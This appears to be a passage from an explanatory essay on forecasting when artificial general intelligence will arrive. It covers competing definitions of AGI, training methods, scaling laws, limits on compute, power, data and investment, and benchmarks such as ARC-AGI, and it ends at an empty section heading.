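# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and telling feasible routes from distant ones

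## What is being forecast, and how today's AI systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, thinks AI able to take over AI research will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a large panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median forecast for AGI was 2050 (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

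Those two dates belong to different events, which accounts for some of the distance between them.

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People now use it for several kinds of very capable AI, so a forecast date means little unless the reader knows what test for AGI it uses.

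*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked about two milestones. The first was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two conditions look nearly equivalent, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for the first and 69 years later, in 2116, for the second. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture physical work, or perhaps thinking through particular jobs first (the survey asked about truck drivers and surgeons, among others) makes people more cautious.

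The Forecasting Research Institute's test excludes physical work. An AI passes if it is on sale, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in the same post gives a stricter target, beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so it is somewhat unclear which standard the panelists had in mind.

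Researchers at Google DeepMind defined AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. In *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). A "Competent" AGI, Level 2, reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one, Level 3, reaches the 90th. Level 4 requires the 99th percentile and Level 5 requires performance above all humans, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A system must be able to learn new tasks, but it doesn't need physical skill. Morris and colleagues thought Level 2 best matched many older ideas of AGI, and placed OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans "at most economically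 valuable work", nearer Level 4. The two companies may therefore mean systems two levels apart when they refer to AGI.

The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. In their 2026 follow-up to the ladder, Burnell and colleagues proposed scoring AI on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Those adults would be much easier to outperform than practicing professionals. The comparison is also hard to make at present because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

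Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. They gave each ability 10% of the score and adapted the human tests to machines. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it newly learns. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

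The same system could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose that in 2029 a company sells an AI that does 92% of the tasks in every office profession better than 95% of the people who do them for a living, at three times their cost. It has no robot body. It can learn a new skill from instructions during a job but retains nothing from one job to the next. The tasks it does badly include choosing which research experiments are worth running.

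| Test | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Fails | Costs more than a person; cannot do physical tasks |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Fails | Cannot replace surgeons or electricians |
| Forecasting Research Institute (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) | Passes | Clears the 90th percentile, the 90% share and the cost ceiling |
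| Level 3, "Expert AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Passes | Needs only *most* cognitive tasks, at any cost |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Fails | Scores 90% at most, with nothing for memory storage |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Fails | The company still needs its human researchers |

The last test, used in the 2027 forecast, is whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A system that ran an AI laboratory superbly but could not prepare a tax return would pass this test and fail all the others.

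*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult test leaves open whether giving good answers on request is enough to count as AGI. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, specifies "highly autonomous" systems.

Better definitions would not close the whole gap between 2027 and 2050, because forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, and that target is, if anything, harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute's experts gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives before 2100. They answered about six months earlier, before the measurements that most changed the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues.

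### Capability, deployment and economic change

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a forecast can be about any of three events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, distinguishes capability, deployment, and economic and social change. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build that system into products and everyday work. Economic and social change begins when the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

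The delays between these events can be long. In the United States, productivity rose across the manufacturing sector only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delay for AI may be shorter, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

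The definitions fall at different points along this sequence. Morris and colleagues count only what a system could do, because law, ethics or custom may keep a capable system from being used. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a product on the market, so a model kept in-house would not count, however capable. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which nobody could confirm without wide deployment. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe "full automation of labor" as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

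People who worry mainly about safety may have another date in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AI has any visible effect on the economy.

### How developers build current systems

Developers of the leading AI systems of 2026 all train a large neural network in two stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning. They then improve the trained network's results by letting it reason for longer and connecting it to tools. "Scaling" means putting more resources into any of these steps while changing the design little. The type of resource depends on the step.

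**Pretraining.** A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next token of a proof or a court judgment well takes some grasp of the subject, so a network trained only to predict acquires usable knowledge. Scaling pretraining means using more parameters and more text, and the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) grows roughly with the product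 of the two.

**Reinforcement learning.** A pretrained network continues text, but it does not reliably work toward solving a problem. Developers next give it tasks and reward good results. The reward comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer or, for some tasks, from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests. In one common version, the network makes, say, eight attempts at a problem. If two succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The update makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to those differences. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the network learns nothing from the problem. Scaling therefore requires not only compute but also a supply of tasks that are hard but within reach,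 with a grader that the network cannot exploit. Such tasks are plentiful in mathematics and programming but much rarer in running a business or a long research project.

**Longer reasoning at run time.** Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to write out intermediate steps, check them and start again before it answers. The model's parameters don't change while it reasons, and the extra performance comes from more computation on that question. Developers scale this by allowing more tokens per answer, or by running many attempts in parallel and picking the best. They pay for training once but for reasoning at every use, so the cost limits in the definitions become relevant. A system that matched a good lawyer only after hours of expensive computation might meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard of skill but exceed its cost limit.

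An **agent with tools** is a model run in a loop by an ordinary program, often called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal, and the model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input text. This repeats until the work is done. Developers scale agents by running them longer, giving them more tools and having more copies work together. Using a harness makes it less clear what a test measures, since the same model can look more or less intelligent depending on its harness. Burnell and colleagues still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and people will use them together.

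An agent's parameters usually do not change while it works. It has to keep what it learns in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once, or in files it can look up later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds that hide a lack of memory and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Others may reply that notes and a large enough window are sufficient. Whether current designs can reach AGI by scaling depends partly on who is right.

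### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A full timeline gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date. Stating only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, leaves out most of what a planner needs.

Suppose that in December 2026, Ana and Ben both give 2035 as their median date for AGI. Ana thinks there is a 30% chance it arrives by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2035 and 70% by the end of 2050. Ben's probabilities for the same dates are 3%, 50% and 95%. They would give the same answer if asked for their "timeline", but Ana's probability that AGI arrives within the next three years is ten times Ben's, and her probability that it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2050 is six times his.

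The most likely year, the mode, can fall well before the median because the later possibilities spread over many decades. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in what was then their modal year, and had to add a note that their medians were later. Surveys usually estimate the full distribution from a few points. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them and averaged the curves.

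A forecast's median also depends on the conditions attached to it. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Interpolating between the panel's figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 puts that point at about 2057. This estimate is rough because each input is a median across different people, but it shows that removing the assumption moves the median later than 2050.

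### Feasible and distant routes

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how it might be reached. A *feasible route* is one where researchers already know what kinds of steps remain and current trends can supply the inputs, such as more of the same training with chips and electricity that companies are on course to have. A *distant route* has at least one necessary step for which nobody has a working method. For example, if AGI needs a network that keeps learning from experience for years, and no extension of today's methods provides this, then the route through current designs is distant, however fast benchmark scores rise.

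Ana's forecast can be read as a bet on whether current designs offer a feasible route to AGI. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that they do. If they do, she gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2029; if they don't, she gives it 3%. Her total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.03, or about 30%. Ben may be far surer than Ana that the route is feasible, but think the data centers will take eight years to build. Evidence that no step is missing would make Ana's date much earlier and barely change Ben's, while news of a shortage of power plants would matter more to him.

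A distant route could therefore still lead to AGI soon if someone finds the missing method next year, and a feasible route can be slow. Some routes fall between feasible and distant because researchers know every step, but the last steps need more compute or data than anyone can supply on present trends. These routes become feasible if costs fall far enough.

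## Scaling experiments and the supply of compute, data and money

Much of the case that current designs offer a feasible route to AGI rests on scaling experiments, which measure how far a network's error falls when developers train it with more resources. Forecasting AGI from these experiments also requires assuming that lower error will bring the abilities AI still lacks and that companies can keep buying the resources.

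### How a scaling experiment works

Researchers train many networks of the same design, varying their size and the amount of training text. They record each network's average error in predicting text, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to a network much larger than any they have trained. Then they train the larger network to check the prediction. Developers care about accurate predictions because they can usually afford only one attempt at their largest model.

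*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large experiment of this kind, conducted mostly at OpenAI. The networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Error followed a power law, so multiplying an input by a given factor cut the error by the same percentage each time. Doubling the parameters, with plenty of text, cut the error by about 5%. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the error only slightly.

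Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger but train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

That advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 networks at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. In one analysis they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the network within each, so bigger networks trained on less text. For every budget the error was lowest at an intermediate size, and these best sizes showed that model size and text should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the results of short training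 runs from the error partway through long ones. Developers make smaller parameter adjustments as a run nears its end, which lowers the error, so a long run measured halfway through looks worse than a short run that has finished. Most of the networks Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

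### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token, the −ln(p) of the previous section. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from the limited amount of training text. The researchers fitted E, A, B, α and β to the data, and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

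Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The size term is 0.083 and the text term is 0.163, so the error is about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly, multiplies N and D by about 3.16 each. The two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the error falls to about 1.86. A further tenfold increase brings it to about 1.81. The first tenfold increase raises the probability that the network typically gives to the correct token by only about one percentage point, from 14.4% to 15.5%.

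The constants have since changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and progress of AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and fitted the equation again. The original constants did not match the data, partly because the 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, a small change that matters when D is in the billions. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original team confirmed.

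| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.4 and 0.366 |
| Error of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Error with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The refit still supports scaling model size and training text together, and its constants agree better with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla (the old ones implied about 70). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that this ratio stays nearly constant at every scale only because α and β are nearly equal. The 2024 constants also leave less room for improvement. They put Chinchilla's loss 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.25 under the 2022 constants.

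*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule gives only the lowest error for a fixed training budget. A company that expects billions of queries may do better with a smaller model trained on far more text, because each answer then costs less.

### From lower error to new abilities

The equation predicts the average error over all tokens, most of which have little to do with intelligence. A drop of 0.07 could come from slightly better guesses at names and punctuation, or from much better predictions of the few words in a proof that depend on following the argument. To forecast AGI from a scaling law, a forecaster also needs to know how error on text relates to success at work, and nobody has established a relation that extends to abilities no model yet has.

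Some early evidence suggested that this second relation might be impossible to find in advance. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. If many abilities work like this, AGI could arrive with little warning, or error could keep falling for a long time without producing AGI.

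In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed the apparent jumps in models' abilities to the way tests are scored. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, scores p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in ability.

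"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned sudden jumps in performance into smooth curves, and adding more test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that others had listed as emergent.

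The objection to this is that a score may improve smoothly because it measures the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score, a measure of error in probabilities that Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice tasks. With four options, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, though neither answers better than chance. The same paper reports that on some tasks performance stays at chance until the model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, after which performance improves, even on continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds jumps that remain when the metric is changed, for instance in modular arithmetic and in translation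 into phonetic symbols.

I would not want to say that either side has won outright, but the dispute matters less for timelines than it first appears.

Useful work is often all-or-nothing, because one mistake can ruin the result. A 100-step task of this kind succeeds 5% of the time if each step is 97% reliable, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore lead to a sudden change in what people can delegate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin argues that useful coding agents arrived in late 2025 because more data and compute had made each step reliable enough that handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it.

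### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers still gain from larger pretraining runs. Anthropic's Mythos model, released in spring 2026, advanced about six months' worth in two months on the company's own capability index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. If so, Anthropic may have made gains early that it cannot repeat at the same pace.

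Since 2024, though, much of the effort has gone into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This is weak evidence about any single cause, because companies were also spending more on pretraining, data and tools.

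Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well tested as the one for pretraining, and some of the gains from scaling it up may be temporary. A developer that uses 2% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can increase the reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold while only roughly doubling its total compute. Once the two are equal, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than total compute. More chips also don't increase the supply of gradable tasks.

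Another worry is that AI will get better only by reasoning at such length that it becomes too expensive to use. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from using more compute on each answer. By July he had partly withdrawn this, after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined software tasks used by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. As the tasks grew longer, the cost of using AI to complete them stayed at around 3% of the cost of a person. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than a few years earlier, mainly because people were giving them much bigger tasks. This is one analysis of one set of fairly tidy tasks, but it removes the main reason to think that running costs are already a barrier.

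If an AI costs 3% as much as a person, a company could let it reason about 30 times longer without paying more than it would for the person. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows five times the human cost, so the AI could reason more than 160 times longer. Wiblin regards this room for longer reasoning as a one-off gain, and warns that thinking 30 times longer doesn't always help much. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Unlimited retries, with a perfect way of spotting the successful attempt, would therefore raise its success rate only to about two thirds.

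### How long compute can keep growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, which together roughly account for the fivefold growth. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027, because a run that takes too long is out of date before it finishes.

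The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than this only while the leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips or use a larger share of their own for training. They have some room to do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

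After that the leaders can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Continuing to quadruple would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centers each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even just doubling that spending each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

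Construction time could also slow scaling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares what companies must do at each level of spending. They can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands within about half a year. A data center takes one to two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and seeing whether it is profitable, so investors who want to see results before committing more money will wait longer each time. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as a simple trend would suggest. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that lead times are fixed, since xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

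### Electricity

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be possible by 2030. It found that power supply would probably limit scaling first, followed by chip manufacturing. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the training compute of the largest models of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If that figure kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach Epoch AI's estimated limit in a little over three years, at about the end of the decade.

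The largest AI data centers now approach one gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies would have to commit to the sites for 2030 by 2028 at the latest.

### Text

Epoch AI has also estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032 (Longterm Wiki summarizes the work). At the scaling law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about 20 times the estimate for 2026, an increase that would take less than two years at the recent growth rate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* predicts an earlier shortage,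 with a 2028 model needing 4.5 times as much text as it will have.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by repeating good sources, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia more than three times. They can also build a larger model than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. With the 2024 constants, capping text at 300 trillion tokens in a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations raises the predicted error by less than 0.001. This figure deserves little trust, since the researchers fitted the equation to runs millions of times smaller. The same extrapolation puts the error of such a run at about 1.83, only 0.14 below Chinchilla's, so if pretraining alone is to supply the capabilities AI still lacks, they have to come from that reduction.

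Synthetic data, text that models write to train other models, is the other way to relieve a data shortage. Like reinforcement learning, it should work best where a program can discard wrong answers before training. Elsewhere, a model trained on unchecked output can learn the mistakes in it.

### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and consumed most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nvidia's chief executive has said that one gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion, The Information reports.

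The same outlet describes capital as the main bottleneck in the build-out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near term, but its test case, Anthropic, is a favorable one because the company's revenue was growing faster than almost any other company's ever had. Wiblin estimated in July that $600 billion of annual investment would need roughly $600 billion of annual revenue to pay off, far more than the industry was then earning. But the rental price of a 2022 Nvidia chip had risen by half since December, which suggests that demand for compute exceeded supply.

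A crash in funding would cause a longer delay if it came after growth in compute had slowed. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, supposes that a burst bubble could leave the compute for models in 2031 at as little as a third of optimistic projections. A threefold loss is a delay of about eight months if compute is growing fivefold a year, but nearly three years if growth has slowed to 1.5 times a year.

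### Why a slowdown would lower the yearly chance of AGI

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that present trends in compute, data, power and investment can continue until 2030. Most estimates that extend further show slower growth after that.

Suppose a forecaster does not know how much training compute AGI needs, and gives each further tenfold increase a 15% chance of being enough. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months, so the chance of AGI is roughly 10% a year. If spending levels off and only the chips improve, by a factor of 1.5 a year, a tenfold increase takes almost six years and the yearly chance falls to under 3%, even though her estimates of the compute needed are unchanged. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, predicts a drop of about this size, with growth three to four times slower after 2027–2029, so that scaling that would take six years at the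 recent pace would instead take 20 to 25.

Ana's forecast in the previous section has this shape, with about ten percentage points of probability a year on AGI arriving until the end of 2029, about three a year until 2035 and little more than one a year after that. Someone with such a forecast should move her median later each year that AGI doesn't arrive, even if every benchmark stays on trend.

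The yearly chance could fall less steeply than this. Better algorithms can substitute for compute, although researchers need compute to find and test them. The stock of chips would keep growing for years even if annual spending stayed flat. The slowdown also depends on AI not having changed the economy much by 2029. If AI systems were by then doing a large share of AI research, or adding whole percentage points to economic growth, investors would be able to afford the next tenfold increase and have reason to fund it.

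## Arguments and tests that look for missing abilities

Critics of scaling accept most of the measurements in the previous section but deny that lower error or more reinforcement learning will supply every ability that AGI needs. If they are right about even one necessary ability, the route through current designs is distant.

The four missing abilities that critics name most often are learning from few examples, learning on the job, modeling the physical world and having original ideas. These claims are hard to test because a model may fail for other reasons, such as how the test software handles the model's notes.

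### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared today's models to a student of competitive programming who practices for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. Another student practices for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, and thought building it would take new research as well as bigger computers.

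Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks handle problems similar to their training data but break down on less similar ones. In October 2024 he found support in *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A system that understood the method should score the same on every version. Most models' scores varied between versions and usually fell below their scores on the original problems.

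Part of that variation was due to chance. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly will typically score about three points above or below its average on a set of 100 questions. The second experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but changed nothing, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Accuracy dropped by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost about 17 points.

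Marcus concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on such a foundation. Within a year, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and coding agents became useful soon afterward. The paper had found a real weakness in the models of 2024, but it could not show that their design caused it. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, since agents still fail at much messy everyday work.

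François Chollet, a former Google engineer, built a test for this gap. His organization, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore designs its tests to make prior knowledge useless. In version 1, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Version 2 has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or make a rule depend on context.

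Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so a player who tries everything scores poorly.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
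| Format | Grid puzzles | Harder grid puzzles | Games without instructions |
| Human results | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | At least two members of the public solved each task | People solved every game |
| An early AI score | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | Under 1% (every leading model at launch) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%, or 70.3% with the standard harness |

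The first version stayed hard for AI models for about five years. Larger pretraining runs raised the score only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The second version stayed hard for about 16 months. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 a task. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026.

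A model reached a near-perfect score on the third test, ARC-AGI-3, less than six months after its launch. When the test launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported that no leading model scored even 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and code. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

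That last figure depends on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes older parts of a long session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the provider adapter, at a cost of $19,000. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December the best score with the standard harness was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize believes an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, so by its own criterion some of the gap remains.

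Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

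People were still cheaper, at about $13 to $18 a game. Astra's $19,000 run covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games, so it cost at least $139 a game. That is roughly eight times the higher human figure and over the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit. But prices are falling quickly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-source model, cut down to fit on a single graphics card, that scored 75.6% on the version 3 public leaderboard in nine hours.

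The scores may overstate how much general intelligence is involved. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on the version 2 public leaderboard, and few people would call it a general reasoner. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that developers cannot have a model memorize them, but developers can still train on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

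Chollet was right that bigger pretraining runs alone would not teach a model to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Models gained that ability once developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which are both part of current designs. Sutskever's claim is harder to settle with these tests, because they measure how quickly a finished model learns a game, while his claim also concerns the enormous amount of training that came before. A model that needs trillions of tokens to become a quick learner may still learn quickly afterward, except in fields where nobody can supply the training.

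### Learning on the job

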